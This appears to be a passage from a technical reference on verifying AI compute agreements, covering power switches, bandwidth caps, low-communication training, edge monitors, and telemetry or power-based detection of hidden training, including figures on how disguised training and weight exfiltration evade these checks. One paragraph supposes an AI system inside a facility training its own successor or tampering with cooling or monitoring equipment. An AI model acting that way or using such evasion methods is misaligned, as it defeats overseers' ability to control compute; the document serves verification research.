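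To stop such a job, the monitor needs control over the accelerator's reset or its power supply. A reset works only if the accelerator responds to it, so a verifier who distrusts the chip would prefer a switch on the power supply. If that switch cuts the power when a one-day licence expires, an H100 can do at most 8.6 × 10^19 FLOPs after the last renewal. This is tiny compared with a large training run, but about 20 times what the fine-tuning job described earlier needed.

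An operator who removes the monitor also removes the switch, so the secure enclosure would still have to disable the accelerator after a break-in. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that send a surge of voltage through the chip, which builders could add to existing hardware. Antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, would have to be designed into the chip. A more experimental option is to coat the chip with nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.

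### Fixed sets and bandwidth caps

Large training runs need thousands of accelerators that exchange data, so limiting communication can limit the size of a run. Scher and Thiergart build on the idea of a fixed set from a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues. In a fixed set, the manufacturer would give each accelerator fast connections to a small group of others and only a slow connection to everything else. Scher and Thiergart would instead do this with networking equipment in existing data centres, and would use inspectors and security cameras to check that nobody had changed it.

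Petrie and Aarne suggest using encryption to form the groups:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which.
2. The guarantee processor beside each sender asks an outside authority for permission. The authority can refuse, or set limits on bandwidth or time.
3. If the authority agrees, it returns a certificate and the public keys of the permitted receivers.
4. The sender's guarantee processor chooses a session key and encrypts it so that only those receivers can recover it. It then uses this key to encrypt everything the accelerator sends.

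An accelerator outside the group could not read the data even if someone ran a cable to it. Any switch that adds up gradients would also need the keys, and therefore its own guarantee processor.

Both kinds of set need an exit for the answers to users, and an operator could use that exit to carry weights from one set to another. A fixed set therefore also needs a cap on its outside traffic. To find a suitable cap, Scher and Thiergart took a group (or pod) of 128 H100s and the Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters:

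- **Training:** each pod sends and receives about 810 GB of gradients per step. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so this requires about 131 GB/s in each direction.
- **Inference:** the pod can read about 40,000 tokens of users' questions per second. At 17 bits per token, this requires 85 kB/s.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. To allow for better training methods, they assumed that pods could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100, which lowers the requirement to 13 MB/s. They proposed a cap of 1 Mbit/s, or 125 kB/s, in each direction, which would slow even this improved training by a factor of about 100.

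They also considered splitting the model's layers among pods, which would pass activations from one to the next. For a model with a width of 5,000, the cap would allow 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Llama 3's training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

At 125 kB/s, loading the Llama model would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection at intervals, for example once every 48 hours. This exception could weaken the cap, because a pod that could load the model in 16 seconds at 400 Gbit/s could also send out a full set of updated weights in the same time. Pods could then combine their training every two days. The equipment could prevent this by limiting the fast connection to incoming traffic.

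The cap also does not limit training within a pod. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would need just over six years to reach 10^25 FLOPs, but 128 MI455Xs would need about 15 months. nacicankaya points out that a pod of Google's TPUs can already contain more than 9,000 accelerators, enough to complete a frontier training run without sending any training traffic to another pod.

### Training with rare exchanges

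The cap depends on training needing far more communication than inference. Research on low-communication training has been narrowing that gap. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps without contacting the others. The groups then average the changes in their weights and use the result to update a shared set of weights, from which they all continue. This reduces total traffic by a factor of *H*.

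*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that methods in this family had worked for models with up to 10 billion parameters and reduced communication by up to 500 times. It adds that researchers had mostly compared prediction error during pre-training and had rarely tested how well the models performed tasks after fine-tuning.

In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a model with 107 billion parameters over connections of 1 Gbit/s. Rare exchanges alone were not enough at this size. For 100 billion parameters and three clusters, they calculated that each exchange would involve 533 GB and take 1.18 hours, while the 500 training steps between exchanges would take about 0.13 hours. They therefore compressed the updates and sent them during the next round of training, so each update took effect one round late. They report that training was 357 times as fast as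 with an ordinary all-reduce over the same network, with "negligible degradation" in how well the model learned.

Other work makes training less dependent on reaching every group. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, uses a central synchroniser that combines updates as soon as a minimum number of groups have sent theirs. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, a cluster split into 16 independent groups did useful work 86% of the time, compared with 40% for conventional training that carries on with fewer chips after a failure. The real experiments used about a thousand chips, and the paper reports results comparable to standard training for both dense and mixture-of-experts models. A monitor that blocked one group's traffic would therefore not stop such a run, because the other groups would continue without it.

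*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) removes the requirement that all groups agree on the same weights at each exchange. It reports learning that is comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matches it, and better tolerance of failed communication. Slow networks still cause delays, and *NoLoCo* (2025) notes that a single synchronisation can take several minutes when the accelerators are widely scattered.

*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) directly compares savings and quality, using a GPT-NeoX language model trained on two and on four nodes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

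| Method | Data exchanged, 2 nodes | Perplexity, 2 nodes | Data exchanged, 4 nodes | Perplexity, 4 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 200,000 GB | 34.13 | 300,000 GB | 34.12 |
| DiLoCo, every 128 steps | 94 GB | 35.35 | 141 GB | 33.33 |
| DiLoCo, every 512 steps | 23.6 GB | 36.37 | 35.5 GB | 35.99 |
| The paper's own method, every 128 steps | 6.7 GB | 35.48 | 16.8 GB | 35.48 |

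With two nodes, DiLoCo's perplexity was 3.6% worse than standard training's when the nodes exchanged updates every 128 steps, and 6.6% worse when they did so every 512. With four nodes, the 128-step version did slightly better than standard training. The first row is hard to compare with the others, because exchanging updates 128 times less often should cut traffic by a factor of about 128, not 2,000. In the more informative last row, the new method sent 14 times less data than DiLoCo on two nodes at the same interval, with almost the same perplexity.

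Qi and colleagues' network ran at 1 Gbit/s, 1,000 times the 1 Mbit/s cap, so replacing a data centre's fast cables with ordinary Ethernet would not have stopped them. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that their limits would have to be stricter than a switch to Ethernet.

Under the cap, each pod would have to train alone for a long time between exchanges. Let *N* be the number of parameters, *P* the pod's computing rate, *c* the compression factor and *r* the cap in bytes per second. Sending one update at 16 bits per parameter takes 2*N*/(*cr*) seconds. The pod processes *P*/(6*N*) tokens per second, so it processes *P*/(3*cr*) tokens while sending the update, regardless of model size. For 128 H100s at 40% utilisation and hundredfold compression, this is about 1.4 billion tokens.

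In the Llama 3 run, each pod processed about 131,000 tokens per step, so 1.4 billion tokens would take roughly 10,000 steps. That is 20 times the longest interval in the table, at which quality had already begun to fall. If the operator exchanged updates every 500 steps instead, the pods would spend most of their time waiting, and 128 of them would do about as much work as six.

On this evidence, the cap would still prevent an efficient training run across many pods, but the margin depends heavily on how much the updates can be compressed. Qi and colleagues argue that the common methods cannot compress updates more than tenfold without harming the model. If so, the interval would have to be 200 times the longest in the table. Scher and Thiergart based their hundredfold figure on fine-tuning, which may tolerate more compression than pre-training. They expect the right cap to change as methods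 improve.

They also point out that the cap would not slow training much if most of the computation went into writing synthetic examples, because the pods would then mainly exchange text, which the cap has to let through. The cap might also be too low for an honest operator that generates images and video.

### Keeping results inside the data centre

Cankaya and colleagues propose a hashing device for the edge of the data centre. It targets the results of a hidden computation, which have to leave the data centre to be useful elsewhere. If an auditor can account for everything that leaves, the operator may still run a hidden job but will gain little from it.

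The device would sit between the point where incoming traffic is decrypted and the data centre's internal network. Besides hashing the contents of outgoing traffic, it removes places where the operator could hide a message:

1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the operator could choose freely. The replacement values come from random numbers that the operator and the verifier generate together.
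2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals little.

Passive splitters on the optical fibres let each side check the other's equipment.

The audit can find a violation only after the data has left. A 1 TB file crosses a 100 Gbit/s link in 80 seconds, and the auditor may not ask about it until days later. The risk of discovery may deter an operator who wants to remain in the agreement, but one who is ready to abandon it would already have the file. To stop the file from leaving, the monitor would have to hold outputs until someone had checked them, or limit how fast they could leave.

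The table shows how long four outputs would take to leave a pod of 128 H100s. The first column uses Scher and Thiergart's cap. The second uses a tighter cap of 17 kB/s, which they calculate is enough for the text such a pod generates. The third assumes that the verifier can explain nearly all the traffic and that an operator can hide only 100 bit/s in it. nacicankaya gives this figure as a rough guess for a whole data centre and says it needs testing on real traffic.

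| Output | Cap of 125 kB/s | Cap of 17 kB/s | 100 bit/s of hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion weights at 16 bits (810 GB) | 75 days | 1.5 years | about 2,000 years |
| 8 billion weights at 16 bits (16 GB) | 1.5 days | 11 days | 41 years |
| Adapter with 100 million weights (200 MB) | 27 minutes | 3.3 hours | 6 months |
| Answer of 1,000 tokens (2.1 kB) | 0.02 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 3 minutes |

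A cap works best against sending out a large weight file, but the operator can shorten these times. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka suggesting that a thief could compress a model to about one bit per weight and repair the damage with further training. Sending out the largest model in the table would then take less than five days under the first cap. If the cap applied to each pod separately, 128 pods could also send one part each, which would get the uncompressed file out in 14 hours.

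A single cap for the whole data centre would prevent this, but it would have to be high enough for honest traffic. Chat services usually wrap each token in about 250 bytes of formatting. nacicankaya estimates that 200,000 accelerators would produce about 600 Gbit/s of such traffic, and a 1 TB file could leave at that rate in 13 seconds. Unless the operator removed the formatting first, a cap on volume would offer little protection, and the verifier would have to rely on checking the contents.

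**A short answer** can get past any practical cap. Even a cap of 100 bit/s would allow about six tokens a second, or half a million a day. The size of an answer also doesn't show how much computation produced it, since a month of computation on thousands of accelerators might produce only the name of one chemical compound. Cankaya and colleagues accept that no design can block every hidden bit. They estimate that an operator could send about 1,000 bits a day just by faking hardware failures at a normal rate. They regard hidden computation combined with very small signals as the main remaining risk.

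An AI system acting within the facility may not need to send anything out. It could train its own successor, or interfere with the cooling or the monitoring equipment, possibly without changing the outgoing traffic. Staff could also read its results on a screen in the building and remember them. The operator might store a forbidden model, then withdraw from the agreement and remove the monitors, in which case containment would only have delayed the model's use. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the monitored links are the only way out and that someone guards the building, but they leave the physical security to others.

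The design also does not restrict hidden messages going in. Users' questions can contain almost any text, so an operator could use them to start a secret job.

### Monitoring the edge or each accelerator

The main advantage of the edge is its low traffic. The NVLink connections of 200,000 H100s could carry about 180 million GB/s in total, 2.4 million times the 75 GB/s that nacicankaya estimates for the edge. A device at the edge can hash all the traffic there, and delaying it by 10 milliseconds is acceptable because users already wait 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token. The same delay at every exchange between accelerators would slow training badly.

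However, an edge monitor can't stop accelerators inside the data centre from working together. A monitor on each accelerator could block connections within an unapproved group, and could cut off one accelerator without affecting the others. Such monitors could limit the scale of training directly, whether or not the results left the data centre.

Internal traffic would also give the verifier evidence that traffic at the edge lacks. Traffic from storage shows when an operator loads an undeclared model or saves a training run. A single captured array of gradients or activations is distinctive enough to identify the computation it came from. nacicankaya suggests putting splitters on all 256 optical links that connect a unit of 256 accelerators to the rest of the cluster. A switch would pass traffic from one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording equipment. Capturing 0.01% of the traffic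 would produce about 20 Gbit/s per unit. The operator could not predict which data the verifier would get, so the sample would probably include some gradients from a hidden training run that exchanged them for weeks.

These splitters work only on optical fibre, and many of the fastest connections inside a rack are copper. Tapping those would probably require help from the makers of the switches or the chips that refresh the signal. nacicankaya says a secret job that stays within one such rack is arguably the worst case for a verifier, and expects Nvidia's planned NVL576 system to be powerful enough to pre-train one of today's frontier models by itself. The operator would still have to send instructions in and results out through the edge, and load any undeclared model past the taps on storage.

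A monitor on every NVLink connection would detect the exchanges within that rack, but not a job that ran inside a single package. If such a job also produced only a short answer, neither kind of monitor would likely reveal it. For this case, Cankaya and colleagues recommend independent evidence of how much computing the accelerators are doing.

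## Measurements that reach inside the package

An accelerator draws power whenever it computes, even when nothing crosses its links. A verifier can measure that power from outside, or it can request counters and memory contents from the accelerator itself. The table starts with the measurement that depends most on the accelerator's honesty and ends with the one that depends on it least. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.)

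| Measurement | Where the data comes from | What it adds to link traffic | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | The accelerator | Activity while the links are silent, and often the type of workload | Whether the numbers are true |
| HBM reads by DMA | The accelerator, in reply to a request | Memory contents | Whether the bytes really came from HBM |
| Recomputation of sampled results | The verifier's processor, using data from the accelerator | Whether a declared operation gave the right result | What else the accelerator ran |
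| Current or power sensing | The verifier's own sensor | Activity while the links are silent, and often the type of workload | Which model ran, and how many operations it took |

### Counters that the accelerator reports

Performance counters are circuits that count events inside the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that these counters could report FLOPs, memory accesses and link use. The FLOP and memory-access counts would keep rising while a kernel ran for hours without any link traffic.

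Much cruder readings can already distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine values that Nvidia's chips report through standard management software, including power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and PCIe traffic. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs, about 117 accelerator-hours, on nine Nvidia chip models ranging from a laptop card to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other cases, including scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. In 421 of the training runs, the training was disguised as other work. Taking the readings did not measurably slow the workloads, whereas an earlier method that used a detailed profiler added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

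Rahman and Tajdari's classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on runs outside its training data. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. Trained on eight accelerator models and tested on the ninth, it scored at least 99.4%. A classifier trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

Disguised training was harder to detect. The classifier averaged 95.2% on types of disguise it had not seen. Adding disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier lowered the average to 92.2%, and detection rates for those disguises ranged from 43% to 87%. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several accelerators, partly because the exchanges between them leave extra traces. It was therefore weakest on training within one accelerator,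 where a link monitor also has the least to record.

More detailed counters can help identify the architecture. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) used an Nvidia profiling tool that lists the kernels a program ran and summarises their running times. The method identified the right architecture among 90 candidates every time, but accuracy fell to 75% when it was applied across different accelerator models. In modules that join a CPU to an accelerator, such a profile could replace some of the command stream that an external monitor loses. However, the method only recognises architectures on its list, and the operator has to allow profiling.

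All these results assume genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari point out that an operator who controls the software could return false values. They call for a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a signed channel to the verifier, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. These protections would stop software from falsifying the readings, but if the chip itself produces false values, a signature only proves that they came from that chip.

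### Memory reads that pass through the accelerator

Reading HBM by DMA gives the verifier data instead of a summary. Nvidia already lets other makers' devices do this, so a guarantee processor could sit in a spare PCIe slot or on the network card. A read works like this:

1. The guarantee processor sends a request for the data at a certain address.
2. The request travels over PCIe, often through switches or the CPU, to the accelerator.
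3. The accelerator works out which part of HBM the address refers to, and its memory controller fetches the bytes.
4. The reply returns by the same route.

The guarantee processor receives the bytes but has no independent evidence of where they came from. An altered accelerator, or another altered device on the route, could send a stored copy of the data the verifier expects. If the accelerator signed its replies, the devices in between could no longer change them, but an altered accelerator could still sign false data.

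False answers are harder to sustain when the verifier can compare them with other evidence. If a link monitor has recorded an array of activations that one accelerator sent to another, the verifier could request the same array from HBM, check that the two copies match, and then check that the array follows from the data before it. To sustain a false answer, the accelerator would also need false versions of all the related arrays. Petrie and Aarne list as an open question whether checks can be designed so that an attacker's work grows with every operation. A self-contained workload sends few values across a link, so the verifier has less to compare, and the memory-filling checks described earlier would be more useful.

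Reading memory through DMA also conflicts with confidential computing. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia's version blocks other makers' devices from reading memory, so Nvidia might have to change it before a guarantee processor could use DMA.

### Recomputing a sample of the results

A verifier can also test whether the accelerator's arithmetic is correct. In the version that Petrie and Aarne recommend for research, the operator declares each operation as the accelerator performs it, including the memory locations of its inputs and output. The guarantee processor chooses some operations at random, reads their inputs, recalculates part of each output and compares the result with the accelerator's. It doesn't have to predict which branches a program will take, because the declarations list the operations that took place.

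Petrie and Aarne's benchmark is to match one of a Blackwell chip's 192 processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. This is a design goal, not the result of a test, and they think a slower processor might also work.

Getting the data to the guarantee processor may be harder than doing the arithmetic. In the earlier multiplication of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, checking one entry of the result requires a full row and a full column, about 33 kB at 16 bits per number, but only about 16,000 FLOPs. If the data arrives at the one-way peak of an H100's PCIe connection, 64 GB/s, the processor can do only 3.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, the benchmark would be about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the processor would be idle more than 99% of the time.

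Checking a block of 128 by 128 neighbouring entries would raise the rate to about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, because the processor would use each row and column 128 times. However, the checked entries would all be in one part of the result, and the reads would occupy the whole link in one direction.

Checks also have to be well timed, because kernels often overwrite their inputs and the data may be gone by the time a late check runs. Petrie and Aarne warn that badly timed checks could create vulnerabilities, and that rules to make operations easier to check could slow honest developers down. The guarantee processor also has to allow for small rounding differences, as in the replay of inference. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a language for the declarations and a system to check them would take about 20 person-years.

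Recomputation requires less trust in the accelerator than a plain memory read does, because the outputs have to follow from the inputs. But the accelerator still supplies both, and it could have done other work even if the result is correct. Petrie and Aarne suggest checking the declarations against power use, which the verifier can measure independently.

### Identifying training from the supply current

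A sensor on the power cable is outside the accelerator, so the operator can change its readings only by changing the current the chip draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples a second. The traces covered 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

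The classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work. It was 97% accurate on models it had not seen, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class. Its macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, was 0.955. Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, the step that changes the weights. Memory bandwidth probably limits this step, which gives its current a different pattern from the rest of training. A much slower sensor might be enough, since accuracy was still 94.6% at about 38,000 samples a second.

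Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces in which the operator tried to make training look like inference. They tested the classifier on each of four strategies after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three strategies, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, a disguised form of low-rank adaptation (fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights). Adding a rule to detect individual optimizer updates raised this to at least 98%. Because they designed the rule for this strategy, the improvement is weaker evidence about strategies nobody has tried. The four strategies also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

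### Checking the current against declared work

The classifier needs examples of training and may fail on disguises that nobody anticipated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests an alternative that needs only examples of permitted work. The verifier records the current while the accelerator does its declared work, fits a statistical model to the recordings, and later raises an alarm when the current no longer matches. The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling.

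| | Declared-workload check | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Declared work only | Declared work, training, disguised training and non-AI work |
| Hidden training episodes detected | 188 of 188 | 188 of 188 |
| Alarms in 0.475 hours of writing answers | 0 | 3 |
| Alarms in 8.35 hours of idling | 1 | 0 |
| Share of time in alarm during undeclared non-AI work | 99.8% | 0% |
| Meaning of an alarm | Undeclared work | Training |

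The check raised its alarms a median of 3 seconds after training began. The classifier detected as many episodes, but it had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same accelerator and the same declared work. The study also applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one trained to resist disguises labelled all the prompt reading as training. The other made this mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. A classifier that is accurate in one experiment may therefore fail on another operator's workloads.

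The declared-workload check depends on good reference recordings. When the recordings did not include prompt reading, the check flagged all of it, which would at least alert the verifier to the mistake. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the check can later miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work. In one test, the check used a reference recorded over about four minutes and flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The study therefore recommends that the verifier supervise the recording, spread it over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor with known training that closely resembles the declared work.

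### Why power does not count operations

A training label doesn't identify the model or show how much computation its training took. Five seconds of fine-tuning an approved model and five seconds of a banned training run could get the same label. The probes in these two experiments can't measure total energy either, because they don't register steady current.

A power meter can measure energy, and every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tightly this limits hidden work. They model the accelerator's power as

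*P* = *rF* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is the power used for everything else. The verifier measures only *P*. The value of *r* depends on the number format, the numbers themselves, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage, so the same total energy is consistent with many different operation counts.

They express the uncertainty as *β*, the most hidden computation that the power record cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in that time in the declared number format. If energy were the only limit, it would be

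*β* = *h*(*r*_max − *r*_min)/*r*_hidden + Δ*E*/(*r*_hidden × *C*).

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity *C* that the declared work uses. The highest and lowest plausible energies per declared operation are *r*_max and *r*_min, and *r*_hidden is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation. Δ*E* is the uncertainty about energy used for everything else. Suppose the declared work uses half the capacity, a declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, a hidden one uses at least 0.5, and Δ*E* is zero. Then *β* is 0.5 × 0.4/0.5, or 0.4. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the limit is the smaller of *β* and the share of time left free.

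On Nvidia's A100, *β* was 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The worst case combines extreme values that may never occur together, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy still gave a *β* of at least 0.41. With the most additional information and restrictions, such as letting the verifier rerun the declared work under the observed operating conditions, *β* fell to 0.059.

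Even 0.059 can be a lot of computation in a large cluster. If the figure held for 16,000 A100s, each with a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the hidden work could reach about 9 × 10^24 FLOPs a year, just under the AI Act's threshold. Baker and colleagues had proposed using power meters to check that the declared work adds up to the expected total. The A100 results suggest that such a check also needs reruns of the declared work to be reasonably tight.

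### Detecting large training runs from a building's power

A meter on the building's power supply doesn't require access to every server, as a sensor on every accelerator would. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detects a large training run by the rhythm of its power use. Roughly once a second, the accelerators switch between computing and exchanging gradients, so their power rises and falls together. The rhythm drifts as hardware slows down or warms up, and the method tracks this drift.

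Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on simulated data-centre power. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways to hide training, the most effective one escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, however, the method caught at least 87% of such runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale experiments, training this way took 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

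Nobody has yet confirmed these results on a real data centre. Other loads with a similar cycle can also trigger the method, because it detects a rhythm rather than training itself. It probably would not detect a workload that runs entirely on one accelerator, because that accelerator draws a tiny part of the building's power and exchanges no gradients with others.

### Different hardware and false alarms across a fleet

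All the experiments on accelerators in this section used Nvidia hardware, and both current-probe studies used a single H200. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that a classifier trained on enough Nvidia chip models can work on a new one, but they don't show whether it would work on chips from AMD or Google. The declared-workload check avoids this problem because the verifier records the reference on the operator's own hardware. But the verifier has to record every kind of declared work, and nobody has measured how much effort that takes for an operator with many models and users.

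False alarms become a serious problem in a large fleet. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accelerators are secretly training, and a classifier checks each one once. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, it would flag about 99 of the 100, along with about 3,060 doing permitted work. Only about 3% of the flags would be correct. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training.

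The declared-workload check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one accelerator. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Limiting the fleet to ten a day would require each accelerator to average no more than one every 27 years. A recording of a few hours cannot demonstrate such a low rate. The final test included less than half an hour of answer writing, and although it raised no alarms during that time, the result is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour.

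A verifier could wait for repeated alarms before acting, since hidden training would normally last much longer than a few seconds. Waiting removes random errors but not systematic ones, because a permitted program that resembles training may set off the classifier every time it runs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts an investigation but does not prove a violation. The verifier could use the alarm to choose which link records to examine first or which answers to replay.

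### Monitors in HBM or on the compute die

Building the monitor into the package would avoid some of these compromises. Petrie and Aarne consider HBM a promising place for it because every leading accelerator needs HBM, few companies can make it, and its design varies less between accelerators than most other parts. HBM makers are trying to add processors to it so that some calculations can run without moving data out of memory. A guarantee processor there could take snapshots, like the chiplet under the HBM described earlier, and also recompute results without sending its reads through the compute die or over PCIe.

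A monitoring processor inside an HBM stack would still miss work that stays in the caches and registers. Accelerators also spread large arrays over several HBM stacks, so the processors in different stacks would have to combine their data. If the compute die encrypted its memory, the processors would also need the keys.

A monitor on the compute die could have direct access to the chip's internal state, including the counters and memory controllers. Tampering with it would probably require specialised equipment such as a focused ion beam machine. Because the monitor is part of the same piece of silicon, nobody could divert finished chips before it was installed. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any approach. But like a monitor in HBM, a monitor on the compute die needs new hardware and the cooperation of the company that makes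 it.

Measuring inside the package also brings back the trust problem that led designers to put monitors outside the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the guarantee processor its own block on the die, which outsiders could audit. The auditors would then have to confirm that the manufactured chip matches the published design, but Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an unsolved problem. Even a successful audit of that block would not cover the surrounding circuits, which would supply the monitor's readings.
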